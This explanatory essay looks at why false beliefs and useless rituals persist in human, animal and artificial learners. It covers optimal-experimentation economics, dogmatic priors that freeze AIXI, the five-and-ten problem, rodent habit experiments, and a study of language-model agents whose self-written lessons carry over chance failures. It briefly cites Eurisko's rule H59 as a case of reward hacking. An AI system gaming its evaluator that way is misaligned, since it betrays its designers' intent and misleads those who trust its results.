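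Rituals that lose an agent little are the hardest to get rid of, because the agent has little to gain from finding out that they are useless. If the loss were 0.001, the agent would keep the ritual at g = 0.99 whenever q was above 9 per cent.

### When false alarms are worth their cost

An agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about the present, so it does not value learning. For this agent, the ritual is only a bet in which it gives up 0.01 for a chance q of gaining 1.

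In 2009, according to Inside Science, the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko compared superstition to a good bet, such as that of a mouse that treats a rustle in the grass as a cat. Suppose the mouse loses 1 unit of food by diving into its burrow and 100 by failing to dive from a cat. It should then dive whenever the chance of a cat is above 1 per cent. If one rustle in 50 is a cat and the mouse dives at every rustle, it gives up 50 units for each loss of 100 that it avoids, and 49 of those 50 dives are false alarms.

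So far the mouse need not believe anything false. But Foster and Kokko also concluded that animals that cannot judge every pair of events separately can do best by lumping harmless events together with dangerous ones. Suppose one rustle in 20 in the grass is a cat, rustles in the leaves never are, and the mouse can't tell the two sounds apart. If the two are equally common, the chance that a rustle is a cat is 2.5 per cent, and the mouse should dive when it hears either. It would do better to ignore both only if leaf rustles were more than four times as common as grass rustles.

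Diving for cover when only leaves are rustling has a contingency of zero, since it never saves the mouse from anything. The mouse may keep doing it indefinitely, because an animal that dives at once doesn't see what made the noise. But diving at every rustle is a good policy for a mouse that can't tell leaves from predators by ear, and a mouse that stopped diving would do worse.

### Optimal experimenters who stop too soon

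Most rewards are less reliable than the one in the ritual example. Suppose the reward comes in only 80 per cent of periods and the agent starts with q at 40 per cent and g at 0.99. Omitting the ritual once is now worthwhile. If the reward comes anyway, the agent knows that the ritual is useless and drops it. But even if the ritual is useless, the reward has a one-in-five chance of not coming in that period. In that case q rises to 77 per cent, a second test is no longer worthwhile, and the agent goes back to the ritual for good.

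The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a seller who is learning which price to charge can keep a false belief even when following the best possible plan for learning. He called this the persistence of error. Fishman and Gandal (1992) explain in *Experimentation in a Duopoly* that the cost of experimenting typically stops such a seller from learning everything about demand, although enough experiments would almost certainly reveal it.

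Fishman and Gandal give a simple version with two periods. Suppose customers will pay at most 10 or at most 15, and the seller doesn't know which. A price of 10 always sells, so it reveals nothing. A price of 15 reveals the answer but earns nothing if the limit is 10. If q is the seller's probability that customers will pay 15, charging 15 first earns an expected

15q + 15q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

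over the two periods, while charging 10 twice earns 20. A seller whose q is below 50 per cent therefore charges 10 both times, and never finds out if customers would have paid 15.

Competition can make this worse. In Fishman and Gandal's model, customers in the second period refuse to buy from whichever of two firms had fewer customers in the first. If only one firm tries the high price and it fails, that firm loses its later sales too. With these prices, neither firm experiments unless q is at least 67 per cent. When q is between 50 and 67 per cent, a monopolist would discover the true demand but two competitors would not.

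Patience reduces the risk of a permanent error. In the gamble that illustrated the hot stove effect, a risky act pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and a safe act pays 0. This time the learner plans ahead optimally, starting with even odds that the risky act is good, as described, or bad, with the two probabilities reversed. Its best plan is to quit the risky act once its losses outnumber its gains by a certain margin. It then never goes back, because choosing the safe act gives it no new information.

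| Discount factor | Margin at which it quits | Its belief, on quitting, that the act is good | Chance that it abandons a good act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 31 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

The learner's probabilities are right throughout. At a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up on an act to which it assigns a 31 per cent chance of being good, because it judges that another try isn't worth the expected loss.

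The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that this kind of incomplete learning depends on discounting. It cites Kelly's 1981 proof that a learner following the corresponding optimal rule without discounting learns completely.

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove a related result for learners that do discount future rewards. As the discount factor approaches 1, the average reward a learner loses compared with one that knows the truth from the start shrinks to zero, whatever the truth is. The result also covers learners whose options share sources of information, such as a commuter who learns about one route by taking another that uses some of the same roads.

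The proof requires a prior that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the possibilities. Fudenberg and He construct a prior that instead puts a lump of probability on a single possibility, and under it every optimal learner chooses an inferior option forever in at least one possible world. Patience therefore makes up for a lack of data only if the prior is spread evenly enough.

### Beliefs that match everything the learner sees

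A completely impatient learner always takes whichever option looks best now. As in the hot stove effect, one unlucky result can make it permanently abandon the best option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even when the learner starts with many samples of each option, and that they also affect Bayesian learners.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) explains how a greedy learner can stay trapped even though its rewards vary. The trap is a "decoy", an option whose true payoff fits a false account of the world in which that option is the best. Suppose option A pays 0.5 on average and option B pays 0.8, but the first sample of B suggests that B pays 0.3. The learner then takes A from then on. A keeps paying about 0.5, as the false account predicts, and the learner collects no more data on B.

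Economists call the equivalent situation among several people a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each person does what is best given their beliefs, which are correct about everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* traces the idea to work by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993.

A *Nash equilibrium* is more demanding, because each person must also be right about what would happen if they alone changed their behaviour. Even so, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a false belief, as a three-player game in *Superstition and Rational Learning* illustrates. The players move in turn, and each can drop out or pass:

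- if player 1 drops out, player 1 gets 1 and the others get nothing
- if player 2 drops out, player 2 gets 1 and the others get nothing
- if player 3 drops out, player 3 gets 1 and the others get nothing
- if everyone passes, each player gets 2

Player 3 would pass, because 2 is better than 1. But suppose player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would drop out. Player 2 would then drop out if given the chance. Player 1 correctly expects this and drops out immediately, so player 2's mistake leaves all three worse off. As long as they play this way, player 2 never sees what player 3 would do, and so gets no evidence that the belief is false.

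### Hammurabi's river

In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask which false beliefs can last among rational, patient people. They call any objectively false belief a superstition, whether or not a reward ever strengthened it.

Fudenberg and Levine's example is the second law in the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi. A person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the authorities executed the accuser, and he took the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why a ruler with such trusting subjects needed so complicated a procedure when he could have taught them that lightning strikes criminals.

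The belief that criminals get struck by lightning would not last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to test it, because the knowledge would be useful for the rest of their lives. They would discover that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and crime would spread.

The river belief is harder to test. Suppose that anyone who enters the river has a 50% chance of drowning, and that drowning or execution lowers a person's utility by 100. A crime raises the criminal's utility by 20, and a false accusation raises the accuser's by 10.

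| | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Committing a crime when the accuser is truthful | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Accusing the guilty person | −50 |
| Accusing an innocent person, if the innocent never drown | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Accusing an innocent person, in fact | 10 − 50 = −40 |

People who experiment with crime learn correctly that it leaves them worse off while accusers are truthful. Accusers would gain 10 by lying, but they believe they would lose 40. An accuser could find out only by making a false accusation, which is possible only after someone else has committed a crime. Crimes are rare, so an accuser who learned that lying benefits them would seldom be able to use the knowledge.

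Under the ritual formula, an agent can keep a ritual at a much lower q if the occasion for it is rare. With a discount factor of 0.999 per period, an agent that performs the ritual in every period keeps it only if q is above 91 per cent. If the occasion arises only once in 100 periods, the discount factor between occasions is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and the agent keeps the ritual whenever q is above about 10 per cent.

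In their 2004 paper *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi*, Fudenberg and Levine prove that the crime-free outcome can persist however long people live and however patient they become. The false belief has to concern events at least two steps away from normal behaviour, as the belief about the false accusation does. The lightning belief fails because patient people find out what follows directly from their own departures from the norm. Fudenberg and Levine write that the law uses "the greatest amount of superstition consistent with patient rational learning".

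The theorem shows that the belief can last under some priors. An outcome in which people commit crimes and accusers lie is also stable. The argument also requires that accusers can't create their own opportunities to accuse someone. Fudenberg and Levine mention a doctor who murders his wife and blames a one-armed man. Such a person could test false accusations as often as he liked.

The belief would also collapse if crimes happened at some fixed rate for other reasons and people were patient enough, because accusers would then have enough opportunities to make testing worthwhile. At any given level of patience, though, the belief survives if such crimes are rare enough.

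### A prior that forbids exploration

In the cases so far, a failed test does the learner limited harm. A learner that expects a single departure from its usual behavior to ruin everything has much more reason to avoid testing, and being patient doesn't make it more willing to test.

Suppose the ritual agent believes that omitting a needed ritual even once will end the rewards permanently. The expected loss from an omission is then q(1 − c)/(1 − g), and the expected gain is still (1 − q)c/(1 − g). The factor 1 − g cancels, so the agent should test the ritual only if q is below c. If c is 0.01, the agent therefore keeps the ritual whenever q is above 1 per cent, at every discount factor below 1.

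*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the same fear can paralyse AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of perfect general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives more initial probability to environments with shorter programs, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions to maximise expected future reward. No real computer could run it exactly.

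A program's length depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. The choice of language makes little difference in the long run when an agent only predicts, but Leike and Hutter prove that it can make a drastic difference when the agent also acts.

They choose some policy π and construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it receives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The rest of the weight goes to an ordinary universal prior:

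ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ν is the environment with the threat of hell, ξ is the ordinary prior, and ε is a small number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the agent's probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Weighted by its beliefs, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), so it stays with π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95 per cent sure that departing leads to hell, and it will keep to a policy that earns 0.06 per step even if another would earn 1.

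Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent cares only about the next reward, though, it predicts well, because the later rewards it expects to lose by leaving the policy don't affect its choices.

AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of its own policy accurately, so its beliefs are self-confirming in the economists' sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the problem to any Bayesian agent whose possible environments include some it can't recover from, if the designer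 can choose any prior.

Leike and Hutter note an exception. In a class of environments where the agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead learns to act optimally.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a strange prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require that the language have a short translation into some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard language.

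### Forcing the agent to look

The most direct response is to make the agent explore even when exploring seems unwise given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent of this kind that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013. Its average performance approaches the best available in every computable environment, whatever language is used to define the prior.

But BayesExp has to take actions that it correctly expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The standard of success is also lenient, because it compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position. An agent that has entered an inescapable trap can meet the standard by acting optimally inside it.

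Thompson sampling makes an agent explore in proportion to its doubt. The agent picks one explanation at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends this method against dogmatic priors, citing 2016 work by Leike and colleagues.

In the ritual example, an agent with q at 60 per cent that picks afresh each period would have a 40 per cent chance of omitting the ritual each time, so it would discover the truth within a few periods. Even with q at 99 per cent, it would take only 100 periods on average. However, Thompson sampling does not account for what the agent could lose by testing. If omitting the ritual really did end the rewards for ever, the agent would still eventually omit it and lose them.

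*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats the fear of untried acts as a useful safeguard. An agent with an open-minded prior can't rule out that something it has never seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on, so it has reason to avoid novelty. The proposed agent explores by occasionally letting a mentor act in its place, and the mentor can show the agent that an act is harmless by trying it. The share of time spent on this exploration shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/3) after T steps, apart from a slowly growing factor.

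Designers often encourage exploration with a bonus for new or surprising observations, but the bonus may not lead the agent to the right test. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows how the display works, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing.

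Viteri and colleagues prove that a common bonus for rarely seen observations favours the display. If the agent adds up its bonuses over at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total skips the inspection. Bonuses for hard-to-predict observations have the same effect. But rewarding the total information the agent gains about which world it is in always favours a more informative policy, provided there are finitely many possible worlds.

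An agent with a ritual could likewise collect novelty bonuses by changing the ritual's details every day without ever leaving it out.

### The five-and-ten problem

A false belief can also prevent its own correction through logic alone, even when the reasoner has no uncertainty about the world. The AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

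An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It is a computer program that knows its own code and the rules of the situation. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

This may be less safe than it looks because of the statement S: "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

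1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. The agent can follow these steps itself, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof.

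An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5 note. It makes no logical error. S is true in the sense that logic gives to "if", because the proof that taking the $10 note is bad stops the agent from taking it. But S is a bad guide to action, because the agent would have got $10 by taking the $10 note.

One repair is a rule that logicians call playing chicken. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take a given note, and if it finds one, it takes that note immediately. If its logic is consistent, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false. Step 1 then fails, because the agent can no longer prove in advance that finding S would lead it to take the 5.

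Another repair is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, so that it can never be certain of its choice. It can then estimate the value of the $10 note from the times it takes the note. This works well for banknotes, but less well when choosing at random changes the result, as it would for someone who crosses a narrow bridge safely when walking normally but falls off when moving at random.

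The agent could also treat taking the $10 note as an intervention, as in the causal correction for self-delusion. But it is hard to decide what else should change along with the act. For example, if the world contains a copy of the agent, or someone who has predicted its choice by reading its code, it is unclear whether the copy or the prediction should change too. Demski and Garrabrant regard the general problem as unsolved.

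### How these errors resemble superstition

The ritual agent repeats an act with a contingency of zero, and its behaviour keeps it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. It therefore meets two of the three conditions for superstitious learning, but not the third, because reward never strengthened the ritual. A million rewards didn't change the belief it started with, and the same is true of an agent with a dogmatic prior. The five-and-ten agent needs no experience to arrive at its belief.

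Rothschild's seller comes closer to superstition, since a few chance results can lead it to settle on the wrong price and stop experimenting. But those results change the seller's estimate of demand, and it chooses its price based on that estimate.

Each of these agents has an explicit belief that information from other sources can change. Suppose someone tells the ritual agent that another agent skipped the ritual and was rewarded anyway, and that such reports are right 19 times in 20. Its q would fall from 60 to about 7 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.99, testing becomes worthwhile once q falls to 50 per cent, so the agent would test the ritual by omitting it. A reward-inaction learner with the same habit couldn't use the report, because it has only a probability of acting and no belief to update.

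The dogmatic agent is harder to persuade, because it can accept that others have departed from the policy unharmed and still expect hell for itself. It needs a different prior, or a designer who forces it to depart from the policy. Seeing someone else take the $10 note would not help the five-and-ten agent, because its proof concerns only what follows from its own choice. Its designer has to change how it reasons about actions it will not take.

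## Telling a reinforced habit from a mistaken inference

A useless act can persist because rewards strengthened it or because the agent falsely believes that it works, so persistence alone doesn't show which. Skinner's pigeon hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped, but if Yudkowsky's AI believed that an act works once in a thousand tries, it would also need thousands of failures to give up that belief.

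Psychologists who study animal learning use two tests that help distinguish a habit from an inference. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the reward worthless and sees whether the act stops. In *contingency degradation*, the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal performs the act, and sees whether the act becomes less frequent.

### Making the reward worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, which gave them an aversion to it, and gave the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer produced food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Later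 tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness in general could not explain the difference.

The lack of food in the test matters because, if pressing had still produced the food, the rats could have learned during the test that the lever led to something unpleasant. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. A reward-inaction learner could not do this, because it stores only a probability of pressing, not which reward raised it.

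Devaluation shows whether an act depends on an expected reward, but not whether the expectation is correct. The agent whose ritual carries a 0.01 penalty would stop performing it as soon as the reward lost its value, since it would lose 0.01 and gain nothing, but it would still be 60 per cent sure that the ritual brings the reward.

### Giving the reward freely

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. The equipment set the chance of water separately for each second with a press and each second without one. All the rats began with a high positive contingency and then moved to a lower, zero or negative one, and their pressing declined accordingly. At zero contingency, a press was as likely to bring water as before, so the rats slowed down because water had become just as likely when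 they did not press.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a more recent version with two levers and two kinds of food pellet. Each second with a press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, and each second without a press had the same chance of producing a free one. A rat could therefore expect about 60 pellets in a 20-minute session whatever it did. The free pellets were always of the same kind, so only the lever that produced that kind lost its contingency. If free food merely distracted the rats or filled them up, they should have pressed both levers less.

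A reward-inaction learner would not, on average, show the decline that Hammond found. At zero contingency its policy only drifts, so a learner that pressed 90 per cent of the time would, on average, stay at 90 per cent. But a rule that also weakened an act after each failure would bring the learner down towards 50 per cent, without any belief about causes. A decline under degradation therefore shows that the animal is sensitive to contingency, but not that it reasons about it.

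An experimenter can't use contingency degradation on a superstitious act, because the reward already doesn't depend on the act. The experimenter can instead make the learner omit the act, or make the act delay the reward.

### What long practice does

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used both devaluation and delay. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink that came at unpredictable intervals. Some mice had two days of practice on the final schedule and others had seven. To devalue the reward, the researchers let each mouse drink as much as it wanted of the flavour it had been earning, then let it press the lever for ten minutes without reward. On another day they did the same with the other flavour. The mice with two days of practice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning.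 The mice with seven days pressed equally often in both tests.

In a second test, the drink came automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. A mouse that never pressed could get about 180 drinks in an hour, and one that pressed at least every 20 seconds would get none. The briefly trained mice pressed less. The mice with more practice kept pressing and got fewer drinks, and they still pressed more the next day.

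Manusky and colleagues repeated the tests while using a drug to silence neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits. Even the mice with long practice then responded to both tests. They received no drinks during the devaluation test, so they could not have relearned what the lever did. Presumably they had still known it while habit was controlling their pressing.

Long practice does not always have this effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many experiments acts stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, as when rats could perform two acts, each earning a different food. This is probably because an animal that switches between acts keeps experiencing what happens when it leaves one out, while an animal that steadily presses a single lever rarely does.

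Insensitivity to devaluation can also appear early in training. Rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* ignored devaluation after two or eight training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. When the rats could also press an unfamiliar lever, they reliably distinguished it from the familiar one after 31 sessions but were less selective early in training.

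In some cases the devaluation may have been too weak. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* concluded that rats were insensitive to devaluation because they had eaten the pellets many times while hungry, rather than because they had long experience with the lever. When the rats had more chances to eat the pellets while not hungry, their pressing changed even after long training.

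The effect of practice has been especially hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to do so. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested 107 students who had practised earning two rewards for either one day or three. Earlier studies had devalued a snack by having people eat until they were full, but participants might still have wanted it for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues instead told participants that one of the rewards would now cost them money. Extra practice made no difference. About two thirds of the students adjusted their behaviour strongly, and most of those who appeared to act out of habit had misunderstood the instructions or still found the reward attractive.

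They also describe experiments in which practice did produce habits, but only when people had to respond quickly. In one, participants learned which response went with each of four images, and then the correct responses for two of them changed. After four days of practice, participants gave the old responses more often than after one day, but the difference disappeared when they had more time to prepare.

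### Monkeys that chose as if there were an order

The three monkeys in the experiment by Jin and colleagues chose as if a set of unordered pictures had an order. Each day a monkey saw two new sets of five pictures, one ordered and one not. The pictures appeared in pairs, both from the same set, with no cue to which set that was. During training it saw only four of the ten possible pairs from each set, and then the researchers tested it on all ten.

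In half the sessions, the reward for the unordered set came about three quarters of the time whichever picture the monkey chose. In the other half, a fixed preference was costly. The chance of reward for a picture was

1 − 0.7^(n+1)

where n is the number of times the monkey had passed it over since last choosing it. A picture that the monkey had just chosen paid 30 per cent of the time. After one refusal it paid 51 per cent of the time, and after three, 76 per cent. With only two pictures, a monkey that always took the same one would be rewarded on 30 per cent of trials, and one that alternated would be rewarded on 51 per cent.

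All three monkeys nevertheless showed consistent preferences under both schedules, although the preferences were weaker when they reduced the monkeys' rewards. When preferences did not reduce rewards, the order each monkey seemed to follow in training also predicted its choices between pictures it had never seen together. When preferences did reduce rewards, this was true of two of the three monkeys.

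Jin and colleagues give two reasons why simple association can't explain this. With the unordered pictures, the monkeys were as likely to repeat a choice after no reward as after a reward. The researchers also simulated *Q-learning*, an algorithm that continually updates its estimate of the reward from each picture and favours the picture with the higher estimate. It developed an order of preference when rewards were independent of choice, but not when having preferences reduced the reward.

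They suggest that the monkeys carried over a belief from the ordered set, because the two sets were mixed together and all three animals had previously done tasks with ordered pictures. The monkeys may also have disliked uncertainty, and so paid less attention to results that contradicted the order they had assumed.

The comparison with Q-learning is weaker than it looks, because the researchers fitted the algorithm to the monkeys' choices. For two monkeys under the costly schedule, the fitted algorithm chose almost at random. Even if it had learned that one picture was always rewarded and the other never was, it would have chosen the better one only 51 or 52 per cent of the time. This does show that past rewards explained little of what those monkeys did. But a monkey that liked some pictures more than others would also choose consistently, and would carry its preferences over to new pairs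 without any idea of rank. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't account for the order each monkey adopted, and that natural preferences may have played a part.

The monkeys' order is therefore a good but unproven candidate for a false model of the world. It does not clearly meet the definition of superstitious learning, because the monkeys' choices hardly responded to reward, so reward may not have strengthened them.

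### People who never leave the act out

People can report what they believe, which makes it easier to compare their beliefs with their behaviour. The psychologist Helena Matute made this comparison in *Illusion of Control* (1996). Her participants could respond to try to produce an outcome, but the outcome came regardless. She told some to obtain the outcome, and others to behave like scientists and find out how much control they had. Those trying to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and tended to think they were in control. The others were better at detecting that their responses made no difference.

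Someone who responds on every trial never sees what happens without a response, so they can't work out the contingency. Instructions to test the relationship help partly because they change what people do, and therefore what they see. For example, the instructions for the light-bulb task in *Obsessive–compulsive disorder patients have a reduced sense of control* tell participants that it is in their interest to press on some trials but not others, so that they learn what happens without a press.

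Matute and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, give the example of a rain dance. Dancing can't bring rain, but a tribe that dances more often will see rain follow a dance more often. According to *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, people's expectations affect how often they try a possible cause, such as a medicine, and this can produce the illusion that it works. When participants only watch and an experimenter decides when to give the medicine, the participants' expectations can't affect the evidence this way.

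But people can form such illusions without acting. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* (Orgaz, Estévez and Matute, 2013) cites work in which people came to believe in a fake medicine after only observing, or being told, that someone had taken it and felt better. These were mistaken inferences, because no reward had strengthened anything the people themselves did.

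A false belief can affect later behaviour. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants felt more in control of a light bulb when it lit up more often. Those who felt more in control also persisted longer in a later stage, as rewards diminished. The statistical analysis suggests that this feeling explained at least part of their persistence.

Control over events can also help a learner assign credit correctly. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, first taught rats that one light always came before sugar and another never did. They then added a different sound to each light and gave sugar after both combinations. The sound added to the reliable light was redundant, because that light already predicted sugar. Eight rats started each trial by poking their noses into a hole, and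 another eight received the same sequence of events without controlling it. In tests of each sound alone, the rats that had started their own trials responded less to the redundant sound than to the other one, while the rats without control responded equally to both.

This experiment concerned cues rather than acts, and its trials came in quick succession, which normally makes it harder for animals to discount a redundant cue. The rats controlled only the timing of trials, so the result doesn't contradict Matute's. Control seems to have helped the rats discount the redundant cue, but if they had always performed some act, it would not have shown them what happened without it.

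### Four marks

These experiments suggest four ways to tell a habit from an inference.

One test is to tell the agent that the act is useless or that the reward has lost its value. An act that rests on a belief should then change, while a habit should continue until new experience weakens it. An animal can't be told this, but devaluing the reward while the animal is away from the lever serves much the same purpose.

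An omission trial can help tell the two apart. If the reward still comes without the ritual, the agent with the costly ritual drops at once from 60 per cent confidence that the ritual is needed to zero. A reward-inaction learner that performs an act 95 per cent of the time, with a step size of 0.1, drops only to 85.5 per cent after one rewarded omission, and the next rewarded performance raises it to about 87 per cent.

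A belief about a cause should affect what an agent does in any new situation where it thinks that cause operates, even one that looks quite different, while a habit should spread mainly to situations with similar cues.

Correcting a mistaken inference requires better evidence, or different initial probabilities if those were the problem. Correcting a habit requires changing the tendency to act, which usually takes repeated experience.

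The table applies the marks to four earlier cases. Its answers are predictions based on how each learner works, since nobody has carried out all of these tests.

| | Stated fact | Omission trial | New situations | To correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon's hop, on Skinner's account | Has no effect | Weakens it slightly | Depends on similar cues | Weaken the habit |
| Language model's needless search | May stop it for now | Changes it little | Follows the cue to other questions | Change the training or the reward |
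| Costly ritual | Can change the belief | Ends it if reward comes | Wherever the agent thinks it is needed | Provide evidence |
| Eurisko's rule H59 | Has no effect | Confirms that it pays | Wherever Eurisko makes a valuable conjecture | Repair the evaluator |

H59 shows why the marks need to be used together. The system ignores a stated fact, as it would if it were acting from habit, but this is a case of reward hacking, so neither retraining nor evidence about the act would help.

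### Where the marks disagree

The pigeon fits the table only if Skinner was right that accidental reward strengthened its movements. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) describe his explanation as a straightforward application of the law of effect, the principle that reward strengthens the act before it. Timberlake and Lucas argue that regular feeding itself brings out the movements. If so, the movements come from neither accidental reward nor inference. Omission trials might then have no lasting effect, and stopping the movements would require changing the feeding.

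The evidence from the language model's searching is mixed because the model can follow instructions as well as cues. It might obey an instruction not to search, then start searching again once the instruction is gone. In that case, what the model was told would have changed its behavior without changing the habit that training produced. The habit also spread from factual questions to mathematical ones, but the questions shared a cue, so the spread need not reflect a general belief.

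Some beliefs, such as those of an agent with a dogmatic prior, are as hard to change as habits. The monkeys kept their preferences despite contrary feedback, which suggests habit, but they also extended them to new pairs of pictures, which suggests a model of the whole set. A strong initial belief that every set has an order would explain both results, and so would a liking for certain pictures.

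A person can also have a correct belief and a stubborn habit at the same time. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes an experiment in which participants could press a key to earn 25 pence at a time. In some two-minute blocks, rewards also came without a press. After each block, participants judged whether pressing had caused the rewards. In people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, these judgements no longer matched their behaviour. The language model in the experiments by Okcu and colleagues showed a similar gap when it correctly reported a wall and then moved towards it.

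A test without time pressure can miss a habit, because a person who does the right thing after a pause may fall back on an old response when hurried. Tests also show what controls an act at the time of testing, which may differ from what started it. An agent might adopt a ritual because of a mistaken inference and perform it so often that it becomes automatic. Correcting the belief would then no longer be enough to stop the ritual.

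## Language-model agents that write their own lessons

Many AI agents keep written notes on their own work. After a task, a language model reads the record of what the agent did and how it turned out, and writes a short lesson. The system stores the lesson and adds it to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The model can then write another lesson based on the result of the new task.

This loop usually leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged, so what the agent has learned is in its stored text. The model can weigh a lesson against other evidence, as Yudkowsky's general reasoner would. But a stored lesson also makes some actions more likely, much as a reward does in a simple learner, so the agent could fall into either superstitious learning or mistaken reasoning.

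### A lesson written after bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki measured whether a chance result can pass through a written lesson into the next decision. The experiment used 256 invented situations, or "worlds". Each had a recurring job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it at the same cost. A log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool gave success rates of 80 to 93 per cent for the better tool and 50 to 70 per cent for the worse one. A single further failure could not change which tool was better. In each world, the experiment went as follows:

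1. A script described a previous run in which an agent had used one of the tools. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary failure.
2. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. It used the instructions of an existing memory system, ReasoningBank, which has one set for successes and another for failures.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one note, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

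The note was either the lesson, a lesson written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. The table shows the average rate at which 11 models chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Note | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
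| Irrelevant fact | 0.4 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6 per cent | 15.0 per cent |

A failure might make a model switch tools even without a lesson, so Nakayashiki subtracted the change seen with the irrelevant fact:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

In half of the worlds, the log also included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect there was 4.2 points, compared with 18.1 in the other half. Without that statement, switching could be reasonable because the better tool might still be broken. If the tools normally succeed 85 and 60 per cent of the time, switching makes sense when the chance of a continuing fault is above 1 − 0.60/0.85, or 29 per cent. But models given the irrelevant fact had the same evidence and almost never switched, so the failure alone was not enough to make them switch.

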